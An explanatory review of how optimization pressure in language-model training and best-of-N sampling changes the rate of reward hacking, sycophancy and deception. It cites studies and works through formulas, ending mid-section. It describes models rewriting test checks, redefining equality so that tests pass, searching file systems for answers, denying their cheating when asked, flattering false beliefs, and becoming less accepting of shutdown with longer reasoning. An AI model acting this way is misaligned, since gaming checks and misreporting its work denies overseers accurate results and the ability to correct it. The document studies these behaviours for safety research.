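# How increasing optimization pressure affects undesirable behaviour in AI-generated outputs

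## What is being optimized, and what counts as undesirable behaviour

Developers shape a language model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more common. Optimization pressure is how strongly they do this, whether by training the model or by generating several outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. The score only approximates what the developers want, so some outputs score well for the wrong reasons. For example, a program can pass its tests without working, and an answer can please a reader by repeating the reader's mistake. As optimization pressure increases, such outputs can become more common or rarer, and the change can be gradual or abrupt.

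*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small programming task in which a model must combine a few numbers, using each exactly once, to make a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the model could answer 3 × 7 + 5. The puzzle is in one file and the code that checks the answer is in another, and the model can edit both. The model gets a reward of 1 if the check passes and 0 otherwise. It can therefore get the reward by doing the arithmetic, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the check so that it always passes.

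When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly on this reward, two learned to tamper with the files and the other six got better at the arithmetic. A flaw in a test therefore does not by itself determine what models will learn from training on it.

### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs, written π(y | x), which is the probability of output y given prompt x. The *base policy* is the policy before optimization changes these probabilities. On one hard puzzle, a base policy might produce a correct expression in 20% of outputs, a failed attempt in 79% and a tampered file in 1%.

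The *proxy reward* is the score that the optimization raises, here whether the check passes. The *gold reward* is the quality that the developers want, here whether the expression solves the original puzzle. Arithmetic is easy to verify, so Khalifa and colleagues could compute the gold reward exactly. They kept it out of training and used it only to measure the effects of training.

Most tasks have no such formula. To train a chatbot, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, and then train a second network, a reward model, to predict the choices. In the standard version, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out, the predicted chance that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

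σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

A lead of one point in the score r thus corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. The reward model's score is the proxy, and the gold reward is human judgement, which is expensive to collect at every stage of an experiment. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized against the smaller models, and measured both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

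### How optimization changes the outputs

Reinforcement learning is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that gains points for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses points for breaking it. To train a language model, the training program samples several outputs for each of many prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjustment depends only on the score, so an output that earns a high score by rewriting the check is reinforced as much as one that earns the same score by solving the puzzle. However, an output must be sampled before it can be reinforced. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that most off-the-shelf models lack a strong initial tendency to hack, which would explain why six of their eight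 models never started hacking.

*Best-of-N* applies optimization pressure without changing the model's weights. The developer draws N outputs from the base policy, scores them with the proxy reward, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The pressure is zero at N = 1 and increases with N.

A third method, fine-tuning on preferred outputs, trains a model to imitate outputs that scored well. This can also introduce bad behaviour. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts at their puzzle from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of those had passed by tampering. After fine-tuning on this set, several models that had not hacked under reinforcement learning alone began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one reached a hacking rate above 96%.

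The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noted that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the later and better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example in machine learning, an agent that earned points in a boat-racing game by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

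*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. Suppose a householder values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards a robot only for cleaning the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although two clean rooms are better than one. The paper proves that, across the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy can avoid this problem only if it or the true reward is constant. This result shows what is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often a given training run will find a bad policy and how much optimization pressure that takes.

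### The behaviours in question

*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. The crudest form is rewriting the check. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also documents programs that recognized the exact test input and returned the expected answer, programs that counted how often the test had called them, and programs that redefined the equality operator so that every comparison came out true. These three methods don't change the test files, so they technically comply with an instruction not to modify them.

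*Sycophancy* means agreeing with a user's stated false belief. Shapira and colleagues count it only on prompts where the user has signalled a false belief, which separates it from mistakes the model makes unprompted. The best-known case followed an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Lambert recounts that the model warmly confirmed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet.

A statement in an output counts as *deception* if it would give the reader a false belief and the model's own record, such as its written reasoning or action log, contradicts it. Deception often accompanies reward hacking but needs to be counted separately. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

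*Fabrication* means presenting invented material as fact, such as a made-up statistic in a product description or a quotation nobody said. A checker can find it by comparing the text with its source, without knowing how the model produced it.

### Measuring a behaviour as a rate

For each of these behaviours, researchers sample outputs, run a detector over them, and calculate the share it flags. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), for example, sampled one answer to each of 1,073 tasks and used another language model to judge whether each answer was a hack. The hack rate is the share of answers judged to be hacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one firm's safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In its reports from November 2026, the figure is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6%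 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

A count of incidents is much less informative without the total number of sessions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, 217 of them labelled as reward hacking. Nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, so the collection can show what kinds of misbehaviour happen but not whether they are becoming more frequent per use.

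The measured hacking rate also depends on the denominator. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on ordinary programming problems, they divided by the solutions that passed the visible tests rather than by all solutions, because otherwise a model too weak to pass anything would get a hacking rate of zero and look trustworthy. But the two rates can follow different trends during training, because the rate among passing outputs also falls when more outputs pass without hacking. Suppose that 10 of 100 outputs pass at an early checkpoint, 5 of them by hacking, and that 50 of 100 pass at a later one, again 5 by hacking. The rate among all outputs stays at 5%, while the rate among passing outputs drops from 50% to 10%.

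Methods for detecting undesirable behaviour also differ. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors on programming tasks: extra tests that the model cannot see, a language model as judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge did very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Hidden tests also have trouble distinguishing a hack from a genuine attempt with a bug, since both can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

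Zhong and colleagues avoided the difficulty by altering tests so that they contradict the written task. No correct program can pass these tests, so any program that passes has cheated. They used the confirmed cheats to test other detectors. Language-model judges caught 86–89% of them on short algorithm puzzles but only 42–65% on realistic projects with many files. If a detector catches a share s of the cheats and wrongly flags a share f of the other cases, a true cheating rate of p gives a measured rate of sp + f(1 − p). With s = 0.5 and f = 0.02, a true rate of 10% would be measured as 6.8%.

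Chance also adds error to these figures. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports one of Gray Swan's figures, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. When intervals are this wide, a gap of two or three percentage points between two models is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Quality, rate and disposition

The quality of a model's outputs, the rate of a bad behaviour, and the disposition behind it are easily confused. Quality is the gold reward averaged over outputs. The rate is how often one kind of flaw appears under one set of conditions. A disposition is a tendency in the model itself that would show up across many conditions, including untested ones. Reward-seeking, or acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, is one candidate. Researchers can observe quality and rates fairly directly, but they have to infer dispositions.

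Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, and varied only the instructions. When told to follow the specification and pass all tests, the loosest wording, the model cheated on 92% of tasks. When told to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, the strictest wording, it cheated on 1%. On the normal versions of the tasks, the wording made no statistically significant difference to performance. The model's weights were the same throughout, so whatever disposition produced the 92% rate remained, and a careless prompt could still elicit it.

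The hacking rate can also fall while quality collapses. In one training run, Khalifa and colleagues added a strict instruction against modifying the tests. Hacking fell below 20%, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero.

One sign of a disposition is that the behaviour appears in new settings and new forms. After one of the models in *Countdown-Code* was trained on the number puzzle, 38% of its passing solutions to unrelated programming problems were hacks, up from 3% before any training. In these it copied expected answers from the visible tests, whereas on the puzzle it had rewritten the check. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general readiness to exploit the proxy. That seems fair for programming tasks, but they did not test whether it extends to other kinds of task.

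Another sign is that models keep trying to cheat even when they cannot succeed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every way for a model to look up the answer to a software problem. Nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history and then across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. A detector that flagged only successful cheats would have missed these attempts.

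### The dose-response curve

Optimization pressure and the rate of a behaviour can be plotted like a dose-response curve in pharmacology, with pressure on the horizontal axis in place of the drug dose and the rate of the behaviour on the vertical axis. Pressure might be measured by N in best-of-N sampling, the number of training steps, or the KL divergence between the policy and the base policy.

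The same optimization pressure can make undesirable behaviour more or less common, depending on how the scorer treats it. Suppose that a base policy tampers with the test in 5% of its outputs, and that the task is so hard that only tampered outputs pass. Best-of-N then returns a tampered output whenever at least one of the N samples is tampered, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N, or 5% at N = 1, 56% at N = 16 and 96% at N = 64. If the scorer instead detects tampering and gives it the lowest score, best-of-N returns a tampered output only when all N samples are tampered, which happens with probability 0.05^N, or 0.25% at N = 2.

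Using real data on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts by whether a reward model gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user's mistake or to answers that corrected it. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second.

Such a curve is meaningful only if the prompts, the detector and the denominator stay the same at every dose. Context alone can change the rate substantially. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told AI agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no earlier submissions to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. If the context changed between checkpoints, an experimenter could mistake a jump of that size for an effect of training.

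In the simplest curves, the rate of undesirable behaviour rises or falls steadily as optimization pressure increases. A U-shaped curve falls under light pressure and climbs again under heavy pressure, so a test at only two levels of pressure can miss the dip. In other curves, the rate stays near zero for much of a training run and then rises sharply over a short stretch. In a rebounding curve, training or some countermeasure reduces an established behaviour, but the behaviour later returns, sometimes in a form that the original detector misses.

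## How optimization pressure is measured

Optimization pressure can be measured in several ways, and these measures do not convert neatly into one another. The same undesirable behaviour can therefore appear to change gradually when plotted against one measure and sharply when plotted against another.

### The number of candidates

The simplest measure is N, the number of outputs sampled in best-of-N, because the experimenter sets it and so knows it exactly. Its effect on an output's probability depends only on how the output's reward ranks, so doubling every reward would change nothing. Shapira and colleagues show that, if no two outputs tie, best-of-N in effect multiplies an output's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of base-policy outputs that score no higher than that output. At N = 16, the best possible output becomes 16 times as likely and an output at the 90th percentile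 about 3.3 times as likely, while a median output becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

In best-of-N sampling, the number of answers sampled, N, doesn't measure how much those answers differ. If sixteen answers are nearly identical, the scorer has little to choose between, but a more varied set may include a correct solution, a failed attempt and a tampered test. N also has no counterpart in reinforcement learning, so researchers usually use KL divergence to put both methods on one axis.

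### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the base policy. For a prompt x, it is

KL(π ‖ π_base) = the average of ln[π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] over outputs y drawn from π.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B, and the base policy gives each half the time. If optimization raises A to 75%, the KL divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats. If the policy always gives A, the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and further pressure towards A cannot increase it.

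For best-of-N, the ratio inside the logarithm is the factor N·U^(N−1) from above. The average of ln U over the selected outputs is −1/N, which gives the standard formula:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The table gives its value for several N. The last column uses a result from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which proves that the selected output beats a fresh output from the base policy in at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons on the proxy reward.

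| N | KL from the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 99.99% |

Going from 16 candidates to 8,192 requires generating 512 times as many outputs but multiplies KL by only about 4.4. Once the number of candidates is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 candidates and reached only about 10 nats.

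Beirami and colleagues prove that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling, log N − (N − 1)/N, is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It is accurate when each output is improbable enough that the N candidates rarely repeat, and when rewards do not tie. If a model produces only two outputs, A and B, with equal probability, and A scores higher, best-of-2 returns A 75% of the time. The true KL is then 0.131 nats, but the formula gives 0.193. At N = 8,192 the formula gives 8.01 nats, although the true value cannot exceed 0.693.

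The gap between the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N and the true KL divergence matters for reward hacking because tests often return only pass or fail, so most candidates tie. In the earlier example where only tampered outputs pass, best-of-16 raises tampering from 5% to 56%. If the scorer breaks ties at random, the true KL divergence is 1.01 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The true value cannot exceed ln 20, or 3.00 nats, for any N.

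The direction of the divergence also needs stating. It is usually called forward KL when the average is taken over the base policy's outputs instead of the optimized policy's. For best-of-N, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a forward KL bound of N − 1 − ln N, which is 12.2 nats at N = 16.

KL divergence limits how much any one behaviour can have spread. Grouping outputs by whether they show the behaviour can never increase the divergence between two policies. A policy that has taken a behaviour from 1% of outputs to 50% must therefore have a KL divergence of at least 1.61 nats from the original policy. For a behaviour that went from one output in a million to 50%, the minimum is 6.2 nats. A small measured KL is good evidence that a very rare behaviour has not come to dominate the outputs on the prompts measured. A large KL is much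 less informative, because the policy may have changed in ways unrelated to the behaviour.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal pressure

Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy add KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. A tiny, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding very little KL. Suppose that a base policy opens half its answers with "Certainly" and training makes it open every answer that way, with no other change. The KL divergence from the base policy is then 0.69 nats, but if the scorer ignores opening words, the reward is unchanged.

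In experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold reward rose and then fell under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning needed much more KL for the same gain. It also used more KL before overoptimization set in. Gao and colleagues suggest that best-of-N searches close to the base policy, so its KL grows roughly as ln N, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy left by the previous step. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much optimization different methods apply. A best-of-N model and a model trained with reinforcement learning that are both 5 nats from the base policy have therefore probably not been under the same optimization pressure.

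KL seems to work better as a common unit among methods that only reweight the base policy's own outputs. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured optimization effort with a KL budget. One formula for the resulting gain fitted both best-of-N and policy tilting well. Policy tilting multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its reward.

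Optimization pressure can also be measured by the proxy reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning still started with a wider gap between the two scores and peaked at a higher gold reward. However, proxy scores from different scorers can't be compared. A proxy score can also reach its maximum while the policy is still changing. Once every output passes the tests, for example, the pass rate stays at 100% even if the policy is still moving from honest solutions to ones that tamper with the tests.

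### The weight on the reward, and the two meanings of β

Many training methods maximize the reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The parameter that sets the balance between the two is a natural measure of optimization pressure. It is usually called β, but its definition varies between papers. Shapira and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β means stronger optimization, and the ideal solution is proportional to π_base(y | x)·e^(βr). Beirami and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, which makes the exponent r/β, so a larger β means weaker optimization.

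Confusing the two conventions for β leads to very large errors. For example, when β = 0.1 and two outputs' rewards differ by one point, training multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward output by e^0.1, or about 1.1, if β is the strength of optimization, but by e^10, or about 22,000, if β is the strength of restraint. Aouad and colleagues also use β for the amount of noise in people's preference labels, and Gao and colleagues use it for a coefficient in their fitted curves.

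Even under a single convention, the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty, so a β of 0.1 is not directly comparable across reward models.

A KL penalty in the training code may not restrain the policy at all. Training programs can't compute the exact KL divergence over all possible texts, so they estimate it from sampled outputs. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examined several common ways of doing this. One adds the log-ratio of the trained and reference policies directly to the loss, which training minimizes. The gradient of that term, which determines how it changes the model's weights, averages exactly zero because a policy's probabilities always sum to one. A run with a penalty weight of β = 1 is therefore no more systematically restrained than a run with β = 0. In the paper's experiments,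 this setting often made training unstable, while adding the same log-ratio to the reward gave the correct gradient and stable runs.

Experiments that vary the weight of the KL penalty, β, have found different effects on reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking with no penalty and with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports more hacking as the penalty shrank, with the model giving shorter answers, some without any reasoning, that still earned reward. A result from Gao and colleagues might explain the difference. They found that gold reward depended on the KL divergence a run had reached, whatever the penalty, and that in their setting the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other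 training settings. If it holds elsewhere, changing β affects behaviour only when it changes how far the policy has moved by the end of training, so the measured distance is a better measure of optimization pressure than β.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares ways to limit optimization. A developer can cap the number of training updates, the number of candidates, or the number of prompt edits in an automated prompt search. Of the limits it compares, only a KL penalty acts directly on how far behaviour drifts, and only if the KL estimate is accurate. A cap on edits limits how much the text changes, but a one-sentence edit can change behaviour completely.

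### Steps, rollouts, learning rate and compute

The number of training steps is a good measure of optimization pressure within a single run, since later checkpoints have had more optimization than earlier ones, but equal numbers of steps don't always add equal pressure. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled it. After a run has converged, more steps may add almost no pressure. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), by Wong, Engels and Nanda, extended runs on an easy set of programming problems from 400 steps to 800, and hacking rates and performance barely changed. Treating 800 steps as twice the pressure of 400 would lead to the wrong conclusion that hacking is insensitive to pressure.

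The learning rate sets how much each step changes the weights, so 100 steps at a high rate can move a policy further than 200 at a low one. Most runs also vary the rate during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) covers 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. The rate in these runs rose over the first ten steps and then declined, so a late step changed the weights less than an early one. Among runs from the same starting model, changing the learning rate changed when hacking began.

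Deng and colleagues also varied the number of outputs sampled for each prompt at each step (rollouts) from 16 to 64. More rollouts could make hacking start earlier, and they suggest this is because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack for training to reinforce. If one output in 200 is a hack, a group of 16 has an 8% chance of containing at least one, compared with 27% for a group of 64.

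The number of rollouts in a group resembles the N of best-of-N in this respect, but training uses the whole group instead of keeping only the best rollout. Much of the information from a larger group is redundant. *SALT* (2026) increased the group from 2 rollouts to 256 and found that the independent information in the resulting updates grew far more slowly than the group did. Quadrupling the rollouts may therefore make a rare exploit much more likely to be found, but have very little effect once the exploit is common.

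Compute, usually given in hours of processor time, is the easiest measure to compare between laboratories but probably the least informative about pressure, because larger models need more compute for each training step. The totals reported by Deng and colleagues work out to about 18 training steps per hour on one processor for their model with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and about 4 for their model with 4 billion.

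Two runs can match in steps, learning rate, rollouts and compute and still behave differently. Deng and colleagues gave the same starting model the same problems in different orders, and the order alone substantially changed when hacking began.

### Optimization power and model size

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) define optimization power broadly, as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They varied it by changing model size, the number of training steps, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings. In a traffic simulation, they rounded a car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. In a simulated epidemic, they changed the share of people tested, which determined how well the agent could observe the infection spreading. More powerful agents often earned more proxy reward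 and less true reward, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour.

This definition suits the question of whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more, but it is too broad for measuring optimization pressure. It includes model size and sharper observation, which affect what an agent is able to find, whereas pressure is how strongly the reward drives the agent's search. A very large model that has not been trained on the reward can reach a wide range of policies but has been under no pressure from that reward.

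Experiments can also separate model size from optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues optimized language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. Two sizes are weak evidence of a general rule, but the result is a good reason to plot a separate curve for each model size.

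### Pressure in the prompt

In ordinary speech, putting a model under pressure might mean threatening it or complaining about its work. This kind of pressure comes from the wording of the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested it using theories from criminology, including the theory that blocked goals and harsh treatment make people more likely to break rules. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, and told the models that their solutions had to pass every test to be accepted. Some prompts added that the model had failed repeatedly and been criticized, and others threatened to shut it down.

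Two Claude models never cheated. Among the other three models, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the threat of shutdown barely changed it (67%). These comparisons were exploratory. Ozer and Nti's preregistered test pooled the two kinds of pressure, and its result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (adjusted p = 0.093). The rise to 86% is therefore suggestive and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

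In a later condition, Ozer and Nti told models to follow the specification when a test contradicted it, leave that test failing, and report it. This had a much larger effect, and none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Without the instruction, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of the matching attempts.

Prompt pressure also lacks a stable unit. In a separate questionnaire about choosing between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, Ozer and Nti included a sentence telling models that they were under pressure. The models' measured impatience rose 2.8-fold when this sentence came in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier round of the same questions.

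### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can ask for more or less of it. Papers often describe asking for more as increasing test-time compute, a term that also covers best-of-N. However, best-of-N uses a score to choose among several outputs, whereas a longer chain of reasoning produces one output, with no scoring step.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one set of multiple-choice questions, they asked models how they felt about being turned off. As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. Reasoning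 length can thus change a model's answers about itself, but the direction of the change depends on the model. The experiment also contains no reward whose pressure could explain the change.

The amount of reasoning requested is also an imprecise measure. Models wrote more when asked for more, but the length only loosely matched the request, so Gema and colleagues plotted results against the average length actually written. The distinction between the amount of reasoning and optimization pressure is less clear for agents that can run tests while they work. An agent that keeps rewriting a program until the tests pass is using the tests to select among its own attempts, so the number of attempts acts much like N.

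### What a study needs to report

A study that uses best-of-N sampling should report N, the base policy, the sampling settings and how the scorer breaks ties. If it converts N into KL divergence, it should also say whether it used the formula or estimated KL from the outputs, especially when the reward is pass or fail.

To understand a training run, readers need to know the starting model, the algorithm, the reward and its scale, the number of steps, the prompts and rollouts per step, the learning rate and its schedule, and the order of the data. Deng and colleagues publish most of this in one table. Their default was 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, or 256 outputs, at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ and a KL penalty of 0.001. Reporting the measured KL at each checkpoint also lets readers see how far the policy had moved when the behaviour changed. A study should state the direction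 of the KL, the estimator and the prompts used to measure it. It should also state whether the KL is for a whole output or for each word, since small differences can add up to a large total over a long answer. If a study reports β, it should give the full equation and identify where β appears in the code.

Studies should also report the number of seeds alongside the pressure axis, because runs with identical settings differ. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times and repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onset steps differed by 24% on average.

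## Why pressure amplifies some behaviours and reduces others

Whether optimization pressure makes a behaviour more or less common depends on how that behaviour affects the score, as in the earlier tampering example. Shapira and colleagues turned this idea into exact formulas, which show that the same reward can reduce a behaviour under light pressure and increase it under heavy pressure.

### From reweighting to covariance

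The analysis starts from the KL-penalized objective introduced earlier, in the convention where a larger β means stronger optimization. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − KL(π ‖ π_base) / β.

If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, the best choice would be

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's outputs. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = [ln(π_β / π_base) + ln Z] / β. Substituting this into the objective turns it into [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π_β)] / β for any policy π. Since ln Z doesn't depend on π and KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when π equals π_β.

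Optimization therefore multiplies the probability of each base output by a weight, w = e^(βr), and then rescales. Let g be 1 for an output that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other output, so that the average of g is the behaviour's rate. After optimization,

new rate = average of (g·w) / average of w,

with both averages taken over the base policy's outputs. Subtracting the old rate gives

change in rate = [average of (g·w) − (average of g) · (average of w)] / average of w.

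The expression in square brackets is the covariance of g and w. The denominator is always positive, so the rate rises exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that outputs with the behaviour have above-average weights. The rate falls when their weights are below average. Shapira and colleagues average the changes across prompts, so a large rise on a few prompts can outweigh small falls on many.

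### Outputs with and without the behaviour

Let p be the base rate of a behaviour, m₁ the average weight of outputs that show it, and m₀ the average weight of the rest. The formula then becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Equivalently, optimization multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀. If 20% of a base policy's outputs are flattering, the odds of flattery are 1 to 4. If those outputs have twice the average weight of the others, optimization raises the odds to 2 to 4 and the rate to 33%.

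The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy shows the behaviour half the time and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears when the base policy almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes. That conclusion holds only when outputs with the behaviour and outputs without it have similar average weights. A behaviour found in one output in 1,000 reaches a rate of 50% if its average weight is about 1,000 times that of other outputs. At β = 1, a reward advantage of seven points is enough to produce that ratio.

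### Weak pressure and reward tilt

When β is small, e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in rate ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (reward tilt).

The reward tilt is the mean reward of outputs with the behaviour minus the mean reward of outputs without it. Under weak pressure, its sign alone determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. Shapira and colleagues prove this for every β up to some positive limit, but the limit depends on the rewards and can be very small.

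At any β, including under stronger pressure, the slope of the curve equals the covariance between the behaviour and the reward under the policy at that β. The reward tilt measured on that policy therefore determines whether the behaviour increases or decreases. A tilt measured on the base policy can become outdated, because optimization also changes the mix of outputs within each group.

### A behaviour that falls and then rises

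Suppose that half of a base policy's outputs flatter the user and the other half correct the user's mistake. Every correction earns a reward of 1. Of the flattering outputs, 5% are charming enough to earn 4, and the rest earn 0.

| β | Average weight of flattering outputs | Weight of correcting outputs | Flattery rate | KL from base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |
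| 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.28 | 46% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 44% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 3.68 | 2.72 | 58% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 150 | 7.39 | 95% | 3.30 |

In the base policy, flattering outputs receive an average reward of 0.2 and correcting outputs receive 1. The reward tilt is therefore −0.8, so light pressure reduces flattery. At β = 0.25, the weak-pressure formula predicts a flattery rate of 45%, close to the exact 46%.

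Meanwhile, the mix of flattering outputs changes, because those that earn 4 have a weight of e^(4β) while those that earn nothing keep a weight of 1. At β = 0.46, a quarter of flattering outputs earn 4, which brings their mean reward up to 1. The tilt is then zero, and the flattery rate stops falling and starts to rise. It passes 50% again at β = 0.82, and by β = 2 more than 99% of flattering outputs are the charming ones that earn 4.

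Whether a behaviour is amplified or reduced therefore depends on the mean reward at low pressure and on the upper tail, the small share of outputs with the highest rewards, at high pressure. This is because, as pressure rises, the exponential weight grows much faster for an output that earns 4 than for one that earns 1. In this example, only 2.5% of the base policy's outputs were charming.

The flattery rate returns to 50% at a KL divergence of 0.54 nats, so an experiment whose first checkpoint was 1 nat from the base policy would show only an increase.

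Shapira and colleagues reverse this example, so that the undesirable behaviour always earns a reward of 1, while the alternative usually earns 0 and very occasionally earns a large reward. Light pressure then increases the undesirable behaviour, and heavy pressure removes it.

### The best-of-N version

With the best-of-N weight given earlier, N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of base outputs that score no higher, the same algebra gives

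change in rate = N · covariance of g and U^(N−1).

The rate rises if outputs with the behaviour have a higher average U^(N−1) than outputs without it. This formula describes the real procedure exactly if no two outputs tie for the highest score, whereas the formula for training describes an ideal that real training only approximates.

In the flattery example, best-of-N returns a flattering output if at least one of the N candidates earns a reward of 4, or if all of them earn 0. The probability of this is 1 − 0.975^N + 0.475^N. It falls from 50% at N = 1 to 28% at N = 2 and 14% at N = 5, then rises to 33% at N = 16, 80% at N = 64 and 96% at N = 128. The curve has the same U shape as before, but the dip is much deeper because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards. A correction outranks 95% of flattering outputs, however small the difference in reward.

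Because best-of-N relies on ranking, reward tilt doesn't always predict its effect. Best-of-2 increases a behaviour exactly when a random output with the behaviour outranks a random output without it more than half the time. This can happen even when outputs with the behaviour have a lower mean reward than outputs without it.

### How a learned reward acquires a tilt

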